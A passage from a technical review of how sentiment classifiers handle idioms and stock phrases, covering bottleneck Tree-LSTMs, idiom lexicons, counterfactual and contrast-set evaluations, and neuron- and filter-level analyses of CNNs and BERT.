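| Amplifiers ("really good") | 13.9 | 31.9 |
| World knowledge | 14.9 | 21.6 |
| Irony and sarcasm | 20.8 | 18.8 |
| Shifters ("denied", "miss") | 33.3 | 24.4 |

Accuracy on idioms rose by 9.4 percentage points, close to the overall gain of 8.1. It rose more on negation (14.7 points) and amplifiers (18.0 points). Barnes and colleagues concluded that phrase ratings mainly help a classifier learn compositional sentiment. Accuracy fell on irony and shifters, but these categories are small, so a few sentences could account for the drop.

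Even the gain on idioms is hard to interpret, because the classifier trained on SST sentences was one of the four used to select the errors in the test set. It therefore scores zero by construction on the SST part, which makes up 361 of the 836 sentences. Almost any other classifier would get some of those right, presumably including a second BERT trained on the same sentences from a different random start. A fair comparison would need such a control. On the ordinary SST test set, which doesn't have this problem, phrase training raised accuracy on the five-grade labels only from 53.0% to 55.1%.

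### Restricting what a network can pass upwards

Barnes and colleagues identified idioms by hand, whereas Dankers and Titov looked for a way to detect non-compositional sentences from a network's behaviour. Their method uses a Tree-LSTM, a network that follows a sentence's parse tree, combining neighbouring words into phrases and those phrases into larger ones until one list of numbers represents the whole sentence.

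A network can follow the tree without working compositionally. If each list of numbers can hold enough information, the network can carry the identities of "drop" and "dead" up the tree and interpret them only once it reaches "gorgeous". Dankers and Titov reduced that capacity with what they call a bottleneck. With less information to carry upward, the network has to compute each phrase's sentiment early, which should most impair its handling of phrases whose sentiment depends on the exact words.

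They tried three bottlenecks. The simplest reduced the number of hidden units at each point in the tree from 150 to 25. The second was dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, so that the network cannot depend on detailed patterns in a few of them. The third added noise to the numbers and charged the network for the information it passed on. For a phrase with internal state x, a noisy message z and the correct label y, the penalty in training was the average over z of

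β · KL[ p(z|x), r(z) ] − log q(y|z).

The first term measures how far the distribution of messages p(z|x) departs from a reference distribution r(z) that doesn't depend on the phrase x. If the two distributions are identical, the message carries no information about x. β sets how strongly information is penalized, so raising it tightens the bottleneck. The second term is the cross-entropy penalty for the label.

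To turn this into a score for each sentence, Dankers and Titov proceeded as follows:

1. They trained one Tree-LSTM without a bottleneck and another with one.
2. They ran both on sentences held out from training and recorded the list of numbers each network produced for the whole sentence.
3. They aligned the two sets of lists with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations that make them correlate most strongly. Separately trained networks may store the same information in different units, so the raw lists can't be compared directly.
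4. They measured the cosine distance between the two aligned lists for each sentence, averaged it over ten training runs, and ranked the sentences by it.

A large distance means the bottleneck changed how the network represented the sentence, and they take this as a sign that the sentence is less compositional.

They first tested the idea on arithmetic, where they knew the right answer. In most expressions, the value of each part depended only on its own numbers, but in 12% of the training expressions, a "0" in the right half took the value of the first number in the whole expression. A network can reduce "2 − −4" to 6 and pass along only that result, but to handle these exceptions it has to keep track of which zeros it has processed. The bottlenecks hurt performance on the exceptions much more than on the ordinary expressions.

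### Where idioms fall in the ranking

Film reviews have no such known correct answers, so Dankers and Titov compared the ranking with categories whose behaviour they could predict. Sentences with uniformly positive or negative parts ranked as more compositional than average. Sentences that reversed the polarity of their parts ranked as less compositional, as did the SST sentences from Barnes and colleagues' error set, including those with idioms.

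One would expect this if idioms require memorised exceptions, but sentences with sarcasm, comparisons and mixed opinions fell on the same side of the ranking. All of these sentences were chosen because four classifiers got them wrong, so the ranking may reflect their general difficulty and doesn't isolate the effect of an idiom.

Single sentences also show that the method measures what the networks learned, which can differ from how the language works. One version of the ranking placed a sentence calling a film "a no brainer" among the most compositional 2%. Perhaps neither network had learned the idiom. If both process it as an ordinary string of words, their representations will be similar and the sentence will look compositional. The method can only detect idioms that the unrestricted network handles differently from the restricted one.

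A review beginning "highly recommended viewing" also scored near the compositional end, at 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the distinction between idioms and formulaic evaluations, since "recommended" already expresses approval and the network has no exception to memorize. However, this is only one sentence, and the rest of it was also full of praise.

The evidence for a link with memorisation is somewhat more direct. Dankers and Titov compared their rankings with a score by Zheng and Jiang, which measures how much the probability of a training example's correct label changes when that example gets less weight in training. The rank correlation was moderate, reaching 0.46 for one version of the method. Sentences that the bottleneck affected more tended to be ones that a classifier had to memorise.

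Dankers and Titov then divided SST so that the test set contained either the most or the least compositional sentences. An LSTM labelled 39.4% of the least compositional sentences correctly, and 50.5% of the most compositional. RoBERTa scored 51.6% and 54.6%, a much smaller gap. The general text RoBERTa was trained on may have given it many more examples of idioms than SST gave the LSTM, but the experiment doesn't separate this from RoBERTa's other advantages. Large language models are trained on far more text and might have an even smaller gap, but none of the experiments described here tested one.

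### Adding a list of idioms

If the main problem is that idioms are rare in training data, a lexicon could supply their polarities directly. In *The role of idioms in sentiment analysis*, Williams, Bannister and colleagues (2015) collected 580 emotion-related idioms from a website for learners of English. Five annotators assigned an emotion to each one. The researchers wrote patterns to find the idioms in text, including variants such as "spills the beans" and "spilt the beans".

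The test used 2,521 sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English. At least three annotators labelled each sentence, and the final labels were positive, negative or other. The baselines were two existing sentiment programs, SentiStrength and the Stanford CoreNLP annotator. Adding idioms as features brought precision, recall and their combined F-measure to 64% in one experiment and 61% in the other, improvements of 20 and 15 percentage points. The largest gain was in recall for positive sentences, which rose by 45 points in both experiments, so the existing programs had evidently been missing many positive sentences containing idioms.

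A gain of this size is unlikely on ordinary reviews. The researchers selected only sentences that contained an idiom from their list, and the list included only idioms that express emotion. The baselines were also very weak. They scored roughly 44% and 46%, while 48% of the sentences were negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would probably have done about as well or better. Williams and colleagues also cite Buczynski and Wawer, who found few idioms in Polish product and service reviews. If idioms are also rare in English reviews, a classifier could judge them poorly and lose little overall accuracy.

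SLIDE, the lexicon that Hwang and Hidey used, covers far more idioms. In *SLIDE*, Jochim, Bonin and colleagues took the idioms listed in Wiktionary and kept the 5,000 most frequent in a collection of about 200 million documents. Crowd workers labelled 946 as positive, 1,108 as negative and 2,945 as neutral. "Over the moon" and "breath of fresh air" are positive, while "red flag" and "on thin ice" are negative. Most of the idioms have no clear polarity, so a classifier that treated idiomatic wording as a sign of strong feeling would often be wrong.

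Jochim and colleagues checked whether their lexicon's labels hold in real text, but not whether the lexicon improves a classifier. They took the 300 most frequent idioms with a positive or negative label and had annotators judge ten occurrences of each. For 103 of the idioms, most occurrences were not clearly positive or negative. For example, the crowd had labelled "make it" as positive because it can mean to succeed, but it is usually neutral. The researchers suspect that the Wiktionary definitions shown to the crowd workers biased them towards the idiomatic sense.

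The original worry about stock phrases therefore applies to about a third of these very common expressions. A program that looked up "make it" in the lexicon would wrongly detect praise in "I couldn't make it to the cinema". Williams and colleagues deliberately kept literal uses in their test data for the same reason. Their sentences include one about a jockeys' title that is "already in the bag" and one about somebody looking in a bag and finding fish. Even a classifier that has memorised the idiom needs the surrounding words to tell these uses apart.

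## How can a test separate a phrase from the judgement it expresses?

Reviewers who write "waste of time" usually have a low opinion of the film. To find out whether a classifier responds to the phrase or to the judgement, a researcher needs texts that contain the phrase without the judgement, and texts that express the judgement without the phrase.

### A two-by-two test

The simplest test varies wording and judgement independently. The reviewer either asserts or denies a criticism, using either a stock phrase or a plain paraphrase, which gives four sentences for each phrase. The scores in this example are invented. Each score is the logit for the negative label minus the logit for the positive label, so a higher score means a more negative prediction.

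| | Stock phrase | Plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | "I call this film a waste of time": 4.0 | "I call this film a poor use of an evening": 3.0 |
| Denied | "Nobody could call this film a waste of time": 1.5 | "Nobody could call this film a poor use of an evening": −1.0 |

Write S for the stock phrase and P for the paraphrase, with 1 for asserted and 2 for denied. The wording effect is the average change in score when the stock phrase replaces the paraphrase:

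½ [ (S₁ − P₁) + (S₂ − P₂) ] = ½ [ 1.0 + 2.5 ] = 1.75.

The judgement effect is the average change when an assertion replaces a denial:

½ [ (S₁ − S₂) + (P₁ − P₂) ] = ½ [ 2.5 + 4.0 ] = 3.25.

The interaction is the difference between the two changes in the last formula. Denial lowers the score by 4.0 with the paraphrase but by only 2.5 with the stock phrase, so the interaction is 1.5.

This imaginary classifier responds more to the judgement than to the wording, but it still mislabels one of the four sentences. It gives a sentence that defends the film a score of 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability of the negative label. It gives the paraphrased defence a 27% probability of that label, so it correctly labels the paraphrase positive.

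A researcher needs the wording effect, the judgement effect and the interaction, because a zero interaction shows only that denial changes the score by the same amount with both wordings, and that amount may be zero. Suppose a classifier only searched for the string "waste of time", and scored both stock-phrase sentences at 4.0 and both paraphrases at 0. Its wording effect would be 4.0, but its judgement effect and interaction would both be 0, because denial wouldn't change the score with either wording.

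### Testing a component

The same arithmetic works if the researcher replaces the classifier's score with the activation of a neuron or another component. Here are invented activations for two neurons:

| Sentence | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, asserted | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Paraphrase, asserted | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Stock phrase, denied | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Paraphrase, denied | 0.1 | 0.1 |

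Neuron A's wording effect of 1.85 and judgement effect of 0.05 show that it responds to the phrase, whereas neuron B's effects of 0.15 and 1.75 show that it responds to asserted criticism. Both neurons would be strongly active on ordinary reviews containing "waste of time", so anyone who looked only at those reviews might give them the same description.

The researcher has to decide in advance where in the text to read the activation. Some networks process text from left to right. When such a network reaches "time" in "A waste of time? Hardly", it has not yet processed "Hardly", so every neuron would look like a phrase detector at that point. Reading the activation at the position the network uses for its prediction avoids this problem, but a neuron that detects the phrase may no longer be active there.

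Researchers can use patching to test whether the prediction depends on the component. They run the classifier on the denied stock phrase, but replace the component's activation with its activation on the denied paraphrase. If this lowered the score from 1.5 to 0.25, the component would account for half of the 2.5-point gap between the two sentences.

### Matching the sentences

"Waste of time" may be harsher than "poor use of an evening", in which case a classifier should score it as more negative. Human raters therefore need to judge whether the two wordings are equally strong.

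Raters should score the denials as well as the assertions, because denying a mild criticism can be higher praise than denying a severe one. For example, a film that nobody could call a waste of time may still be mediocre, but one that nobody could call even a poor use of an evening sounds rather good. Some of the classifier's 2.5-point gap between the denials may therefore be correct, and only the part that exceeds the raters' gap would count as reliance on the phrase.

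The paraphrases must also match the stock phrases in length. Those in the example are two words longer, so the example would fail this check.

Frequency is harder to control. A researcher can choose paraphrases whose individual words are about as common as those in the stock phrase, but the stock phrase as a whole will still be more common, since stock phrases are by definition repeated often. Adding a neutral formula, such as "based on a true story", partly addresses this by showing whether familiar wording changes the score by itself. Another partial solution is to add a paraphrase that keeps the most loaded word, such as "this film wasted my evening". If that sentence scores as high as the stock phrase, the classifier is probably responding to "waste" rather than to the whole sequence.

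Denying a phrase adds words that can affect the score themselves. If "nobody" happened to be more common in positive training reviews, even a bag-of-words classifier would appear to recognise that a criticism had been denied. Repeating the test with praise can expose this. "Nobody could call this film a hidden gem" should move the score towards negative if the classifier responds to the judgement, whereas a fixed weight on "nobody" would move it towards positive.

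A result for one phrase could come from a peculiarity of that phrase or of the sentence around it, so the test needs many phrases and several ways of denying them. The researcher also needs to calculate the three effects separately for each phrase to see how much they vary.

Some of the experiments in the rest of this section reverse the judgement while keeping as much of the wording as possible, and one removes particular wording but is meant to keep the judgement.

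### Reversing the judgement in real reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise IMDB reviews so that the opposite sentiment label fit, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Each revision is a counterfactual edit, a small change that alters one property of a text and ideally nothing else.

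Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest 20% of reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers edited each review. The researchers checked every edit by hand, rejected about 2%, and chose one revision of each review at random. This left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for development and 488 for testing.

The workers reversed verdicts in many ways. They replaced modifiers, added sarcastic quotation marks and presented statements as unmet expectations, so that a world that "is fantastic" became one that was "supposed to be fantastic". They also changed explicit ratings, for example from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

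The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each of three classifiers labelled correctly. The linear classifier is a support vector machine, which here adds up a learned weight for each word and ignores word order.

| Training reviews | Linear: original | Linear: revised | BiLSTM: original | BiLSTM: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
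| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

After training on 1,700 original reviews, the linear classifier performed close to chance on the revised ones. Most of the words in a revised review come from the original, and they presumably still pushed the score towards the old label. BERT's accuracy fell by only 5.2 percentage points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its earlier training on general text helped, because the misleading patterns in film reviews may not have held in that text.

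They also trained classifiers on original reviews with the edited passages cut out, and tested them on complete reviews. The linear classifier got 57.8% right, the BiLSTM 60.2% and BERT 49.2%. So the passages that workers had left alone helped the first two classifiers predict the label, but not BERT, even though those passages were compatible with either verdict. For example, linear classifiers gave "romantic" a strong positive weight and "horror" a strong negative one. These are shortcuts, since a reviewer can love a horror film.

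This is good evidence that the weaker classifiers relied on words that don't express the verdict, but it is much weaker evidence about stock phrases. "Waste" was among the ten words that workers most often removed when they made a negative review positive, so they often replaced "waste of time" or a similar phrase with praise. A classifier that only matched phrases could label many of those revisions correctly, because the edits changed the wording and the judgement together. The two-by-two test needs reviews that keep the phrase but negate it.

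Kaushik and colleagues also compared the positions that the two workers changed when editing each review. On average, the positions that both workers changed made up 25.5% of those that either changed. The figure was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16.2% for the longest. Reviewers evidently spread their verdict across a long review, so a test that alters one phrase in it may change the prediction very little.

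### Contrast sets

Crowd workers may edit in predictable ways, and researchers who know a dataset well can write harder tests. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that experts make small, meaningful changes to test examples, usually reversing the correct label. The edited versions of one original form a contrast set. The experts edit without consulting a classifier so that the test isn't tailored to one model's weaknesses.

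A contrast set tests whether a classifier fails to respond to changes that should affect the label. An adversarial example instead changes a text in a way that should not affect the label, and succeeds if the classifier changes its answer anyway.

Gardner and colleagues edited the 488 IMDB test reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had used, and trained BERT in the same way. Some of the edits reversed a review's verdict by changing very few words. In one review, the writer was "extremely tolerant" and felt sick by the end, which was edited to "extremely amused" and happy. BERT labelled 93.8% of the originals correctly but only 84.2% of the edited reviews. On a sample of at least 100 reviews, researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edits had not simply made the reviews less clear.

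Contrast sets also have a stricter measure, consistency, the percentage of sets in which the classifier labels every text correctly, including the original. On IMDB, BERT's consistency was 77.8%, so it failed on 22.2% of the pairs. Its separate error rates, 6.2% on the originals and 15.8% on the edited reviews, add up to 22.0%, which implies that it almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. Because the two correct labels are opposites, BERT must have given both reviews the same label in nearly every failed pair, which means the text they shared affected its prediction more than the edit that reversed the verdict.

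That shared text could include stock phrases, but also plot details, genre words or genuine evaluations. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a classifier is right about all similar texts, since nobody can write every possible edit. A contrast set built for stock phrases would at least narrow down the cause by keeping "waste of time" in every version and changing only whether the reviewer meant it.

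### Training on edited reviews

Training on revised reviews might also stop a classifier from learning shortcuts. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on equal numbers of original and revised reviews, its accuracy on revised reviews was 87.3%, compared with 54.3% after training on the same total number of originals. Its accuracy on originals fell by only 1.4 points. The words "horror" and "romantic" lost their predictive value because each now appeared with both labels.

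The gains on revised reviews may partly reflect the workers' style. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, so the edits leave patterns that a classifier could learn. Tests on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets avoid this problem. Across five classifiers, those trained on the mixed set did better than those trained on the same number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp, and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

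Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, replied that such edits can also teach a classifier to ignore useful evidence. They call a feature robust if its relation to the label stays the same in new data, and spurious if that relation can change. Their argument begins with a simple linear model in which the label y is +1 or −1, the robust features have mean yμᵣ, and the spurious features have mean yμₛ. Nothing in ordinary data distinguishes the two kinds of feature, so the model gives weight to both.

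An ideal edit reverses the label and moves the robust features to the average of the opposite class, a shift of −2μᵣ for a positive example. The spurious features stay where they were. Each of their values now occurs equally with both labels, so they have no correlation with the label and the best-fitting weights are

w = [ Σᵣ⁻¹ μᵣ, 0 ],

where Σᵣ is the covariance of the robust features in the combined data. The zero means that the model ignores the spurious features, which is the intended result.

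The trouble starts when an edit changes only some of the robust features. Those that the editor left alone also occur equally with both labels, so the model ignores them too. Joshi and He proved that this can be worse than not editing at all. With all variances and both total signal strengths set to 1, training on incomplete edits gives a larger error than training on ordinary data whenever

‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767,

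where μ₁ is the average of the edited robust features. Roughly speaking, the edits have to cover at least three quarters of the genuine signal.

The same could happen in film reviews. Suppose workers usually turned a negative review into a positive one by replacing "waste of time" with "hidden gem", but left in a complaint that the story made no sense. A classifier trained on the pairs would learn to rely on the two phrases and ignore complaints about the story. Editing meant to reduce reliance on shallow cues would then increase reliance on stock phrases. This example extends Joshi and He's argument to reviews, and they did not test it.

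Their experiments used natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. They sorted human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Learning from one type of edit made the classifier worse at another. After training on inference edits that only inserted words, it labelled 79.3% of new insertion edits correctly but only 55.0% of edits involving negation. After training on the same number of ordinary examples, it labelled 74.9% of the insertion edits and 69.3% of the negation edits correctly.

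Training on edited data also strengthened an existing bias. In inference datasets, a negation word often signals a contradiction. On a test where that cue was misleading, accuracy was 57.5% after ordinary training and 49.6% after training on edited data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, likewise found that adding edited data had no advantage over adding a similar amount of ordinary inference data, though they still considered such edits useful for testing.

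These results don't overturn the gains that Kaushik and colleagues found for sentiment, because those experiments compared equal numbers of reviews. Sentiment may suit the method better because workers used so many different edits. Joshi and He found that training on more types of edit improved accuracy on new data even when the number of examples stayed the same. Similarly, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had a language model write looser rewrites with larger changes, and in some settings these improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did.

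The gains are less certain to persist with much more data. In Joshi and He's inference experiments, the edits helped only with fewer than about 2,000 examples, while Kaushik and colleagues used 3,400 in their tests on other kinds of text. Adding the revisions to 19,000 original reviews raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews from 88.3% to 93.9%, but left its accuracy on originals at 93.2%.

### Removing the wording and keeping the judgement

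The opposite kind of edit removes a suspicious word or phrase and keeps the label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this, including the search for what to remove. Their procedure has six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, receives batches of training texts without labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for the words "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful".
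2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the code with its description and the results of running it. GPT-4o rewrites faulty code, and the researchers merge near-duplicates.
3. The researchers run the surviving patterns on 5,000 labelled texts and keep those associated with a label. An association has to pass a significance test corrected for the number of patterns, then pass again on data held back from the first test. The ten best patterns go forward.
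4. They look at texts where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it usually accompanies. If the classifier predicts the usual label there significantly more often than in texts without the pattern, the pattern passes.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing their label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without knowing what the label should be. Failed edits go back for another attempt.
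6. For each successful edit, the researchers calculate

Δp = p(usual label | edited text) − p(usual label | original text).

They count a pattern as exploited if the average Δp is below −0.03 (a fall of more than three percentage points) and the fall is statistically significant in a paired test.

Step 3 measures association with an odds ratio. For instance, 84% of the IMDB reviews containing "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible" were negative, which is odds of 5.25 to 1. The reported odds ratio of 6.67 means those odds were 6.67 times as high as in reviews with none of these words.

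Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in each of two sentiment datasets, with average odds ratios of 5.14 in IMDB and 4.94 in SST-2. Eight of the IMDB patterns and five of the SST-2 patterns occurred in enough texts for the editing test, and BERT exploited none of them. The average change in probability was −0.67 percentage points on IMDB and −0.26 on SST-2, and no pattern had a statistically significant effect, even at the 5% level. The procedure can give positive results, since it confirmed most of the patterns tested on inference and toxicity data.

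### How much the null result shows

This result is weak evidence that BERT doesn't rely on phrases that strongly predict sentiment. It covers one BERT model, trained from one random starting point, so it may not hold for other models or even for another training run. The test might also miss reliance on stock phrases for several reasons.

Nearly all the patterns consist of single words rather than stock phrases. This is true of all ten IMDB patterns, which are mostly adjectives such as "brilliant", "awesome" and "bad", and of nine of the ten SST-2 patterns. The remaining SST-2 pattern is a list of short sequences such as "not enough", "too much" and "little insight". It appeared in only 0.8% of negative sentences, the lowest figure of the ten, so it was probably one of the five patterns that were too rare to test. "Waste of time" and "hidden gem" are not among the patterns for either dataset.

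Some of the code also matches its description poorly. The pattern for "favorite" in a negated context counts the letters "no" as a negation, even inside "know", so nearly every long review that contains "favorite" will qualify. Several other patterns split the text only at spaces, so they treat "excellent," with a comma as a different word from "excellent". An edited review could pass the removal check while still containing the word next to a punctuation mark, which would make the measured effect too small.

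A larger problem is that the edit has to keep the label. If GPT-4o removes "terrible" from "a terrible film", the sentence needs some other criticism to stay negative, so the obvious edit is to replace one evaluative word with another. Ravuru and Srivastava told GPT-4o not to substitute synonyms, at least in their instructions for inference, but it's hard to see what else would keep a short review negative. A human reviewer audited 100 of the edits, all to inference or toxicity texts, and found that 94 kept their label, but nobody reported a similar check for sentiment.

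If the new word is as negative as the old one, predictions will barely change for either a classifier that only adds up word polarities or one that understands the whole review. The null result therefore cannot distinguish between them.

In terms of the two-by-two test, these edits compare a stock phrase with a paraphrase when the author means the criticism. This comparison can miss a classifier's reliance on the phrase, as it would with the invented classifier from the start of the section. Replacing "waste of time" with the paraphrase in an assertion lowered that classifier's score from 4.0 to 3.0, and so its probability of "negative" from 98.2% to 95.3%. This drop of 2.9 percentage points is just below the threshold for exploitation, so the procedure would not flag the classifier, even though it gives an 82% probability of "negative" to a sentence that defends the film.

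Redundant evidence can hide an effect in this test, as it can when a researcher erases a phrase. The IMDB texts average 231 tokens (words or parts of words), and the test measures probabilities, which change little when a classifier is confident. But redundancy probably doesn't fully explain the small effects, because the average effect was even smaller on SST-2, where sentences average 19 tokens. In those short sentences, it seems more likely that the effect was small because the replacement was another evaluative word.

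The earlier screening step is more relevant because it uses texts whose label conflicts with the pattern. All eight IMDB patterns passed it, meaning that BERT predicted "negative" more often for positive reviews that contained a word such as "terrible" than for texts that did not. BERT could be relying on the word, but positive reviews that use "terrible" may also be more mixed or criticise part of the film. Editing was meant to show which explanation was right, but for sentiment it can't if the replacement words express the same evaluation.

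Ravuru and Srivastava give two conflicting explanations for the null result. In their discussion of the results (section 5.3), they treat sentiment words as part of what the task measures. "Terrible" predicts a negative label because it expresses a negative opinion, so it isn't a spurious cue. In an appendix (A.5), however, they describe the patterns as correlations that "models have learned to ignore". If the words express the opinion the classifier has to detect, it would be strange for an accurate classifier to ignore them.

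Other evidence favours the first explanation. Erasing a word like "dreadful" had a large effect on Li and colleagues' networks, and Pham and colleagues' transformers labelled most scrambled sentences correctly from the words alone. Ravuru and Srivastava also erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's internal representation. Accuracy fell from 92.07% to 72.22%, which suggests that BERT uses something related to those words. They attribute the fall to the loss of sentiment information in general, so it doesn't show that BERT relies on those particular words. Most plausibly, BERT uses evaluative words but rarely needs any specific one, as long as the edited review still expresses the same opinion in other words.

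## Which neurons and filters respond to set phrases?

Editing a review can show that a classifier's prediction depends on certain words, but it doesn't show which part of the network detects them. In a convolutional network, the filters are a natural place to look first, because a single filter can cover a whole stock phrase.

### How a filter scores a phrase

In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg studied networks with a single layer of filters. They trained them on film-review sentences, Yelp reviews and reviews of electronic products. Each word enters such a network as a list of 50 numbers. A three-word filter has three slots, each with its own list of weights, and its score for a window of words is

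score = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + w₃·f₃.

Here wᵢ is the list of numbers for the word in slot i, fᵢ is the filter's list of weights for that slot, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The filter scores every window in the review, but the network keeps only the highest score, or zero if that score is negative. For each label, the network then multiplies each filter's result by a weight and adds the products to get the label's logit.

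Because the score is a sum, one or two strong words can make up for a weak one. "Poorly designed junk" scored 7.31 on one of the product-review filters, with 5.47 coming from "poorly" alone. Another filter gave high scores to "still working perfect" (6.42), "isolation proves invaluable" (5.61) and "works as good" (5.44). These phrases share no words but are all praise, so this filter responds to a kind of evaluation more than to a fixed string.

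The highest-scoring possible combination for that filter is the nonsensical "saves delight invaluable", at 9.0. Across the filters of the product-review network, the top phrase in real text scored on average 30% less than the top possible combination. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that someone could mislead the classifier by inserting such sequences, but they leave this for later work.

### Accidental matches

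Because each filter keeps only its highest-scoring window, it always returns one, even if nothing in the review resembles what it usually detects. In a favourable product review, one filter that counts towards the negative label returned "looking and offers", presumably because no other window scored higher. Jacovi and colleagues call such matches accidental and high-scoring ones deliberate.

To separate them, they first assigned each filter to the label that its score raises most. They then ran the network on many texts and looked for a threshold t above which the network usually predicted that label:

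purity(t) = (texts scoring at least t for which the network predicts the filter's label) / (all texts scoring at least t).

Each filter's threshold was the lowest value with a purity of 0.75. Purity is only a correlation, so the thresholds were also tested by setting every score below them to zero. On the film-review sentences, this removed about 44% of the surviving scores, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its scores without harming the classifier. A list of all the phrases that filters return would therefore include many that are unnecessary for classification.

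### Several phrase families in one filter

Jacovi and colleagues next grouped each filter's deliberate matches by how much each word slot contributed to the score. For one Yelp filter, 83% of the matches were phrases like "was super intriguing" or "also well worth", where the last word contributed most of the score. The other 17% began with phrases like "go wrong", and the third word hardly mattered.

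The filter that detects "go wrong" counts towards the positive label. The phrase sounds negative, but Yelp reviewers nearly always write it in "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". The filter has therefore learned part of a stock phrase without the negation that turns it into praise. A complaint such as "I watched the whole evening go wrong" would presumably get the same positive contribution, although other filters might outweigh it. Jacovi and colleagues did not test such a sentence.

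Filters can handle negation inside the window. One product-review filter scored "is surprisingly good" at 9.42 and "is not good" at 1.70, because "not" in the middle slot contributes −3.40. Similarly, "'m really pleased" scored 9.50 and "'m not pleased" scored 4.24. "Not" lowers the total enough to take the phrase below the threshold, but it doesn't change what "good" contributes.

A network of this design can't reliably tell a denial from an assertion when the negating word falls outside the filter's window, however much data it has. The filters were at most four words wide, so none could cover both "nobody" and "waste" in "Nobody could call this film a waste of time". Each filter's surviving score comes from a single window, and the last layer only adds those scores up. Unless the two windows compete to supply the same filter's score, "nobody" changes the logits by the same amount whether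 the sentence goes on to deny a criticism or a compliment. Networks with several layers of filters can combine longer stretches of text.

The printed examples don't suggest that filters mainly store stock phrases. The top matches include "absolutely gorgeous", "a mediocre product" and "a minor drawback", which look freshly composed, and an explicit rating, "deserves four stars". But nobody has counted how many deliberate matches are stock phrases. The networks in these experiments also had only 10 or 50 filters each.

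### Describing a neuron by its top texts

In deeper networks, most neurons take their input from other neurons, so their weights no longer correspond to words. Researchers usually describe such a neuron by running a large collection of texts through the network, sorting them by the neuron's activation and looking for something the top texts share.

Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, added a check to this method. They studied convolutional networks with many layers, including one trained on Yelp polarity. For each unit (one filter's output), they took the sentences that activated it most and listed every word, word part and grammatical phrase in them as candidates. They repeated each candidate until it was as long as an average sentence, fed the result to the network, and ranked the candidates by the unit's average activation.

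This procedure can compare "waste of time" with "waste" by itself, which a list of top sentences can't do. It has a cost, since no reviewer writes "waste of time waste of time waste of time", and the repetition creates new sequences where the copies meet. Na and colleagues therefore also measured selectivity on ordinary sentences:

selectivity = (average activation with the unit's top three candidates − average without them) / (highest activation − lowest activation).

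In every dataset, sentences containing the candidates activated the units significantly more than random sentences did. However, a unit aligned with "legal", "law" and "legislative" in one of the translation networks also responded strongly to a sentence about safe animal feed that contains none of those words.

### Phrase and domain neurons in BERT

Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, applied the method to BERT on a much larger scale. They treated each of the 768 numbers that each of BERT's 12 layers outputs as a neuron, 9,216 in all. They fed the network 82 million sentences from books, Wikipedia, tweets, film reviews and news, and for each neuron kept the 10,000 sentences that activated it most. A program then searched these sentences for frequent words and word patterns, including patterns with gaps.

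Some neurons clearly responded more strongly to certain wording or subjects. The top sentences for one neuron in layer 6 often contained "going to have" and "we have to". Another neuron responded more strongly to sentences about the United States, and a third to tweets, which made up 82.2% of its top sentences but only about 2% of the collection. None of the printed patterns was a stock phrase from reviews.

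Oba and colleagues also named a "positive neuron", because 80.2% of its top sentences were positive tweets. Its characteristic words included "love", "welcome" and "good". But the neuron doesn't respond only to approval, since "chapter" was also a characteristic word, and "Chapter" three times in a row was one of its most frequent patterns.

The method of ranking sentences may explain part of the pattern. It averaged a neuron's activation over all the words in a sentence, and averages over a few words vary more than averages over many, so short sentences are more likely to reach an extreme value. The positive neuron's top sentences averaged 8.1 tokens, compared with 18.9 for the whole collection.

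Oba and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on the sentiment of tweets and repeated the analysis. Neurons in the deeper layers became more selective for positive or negative text, while those in the early layers stayed largely unselective. This fits a network that recognises wording early and combines it into a classification later, but the researchers measured only what the neurons responded to and did not switch any of them off.

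### Why top texts mislead

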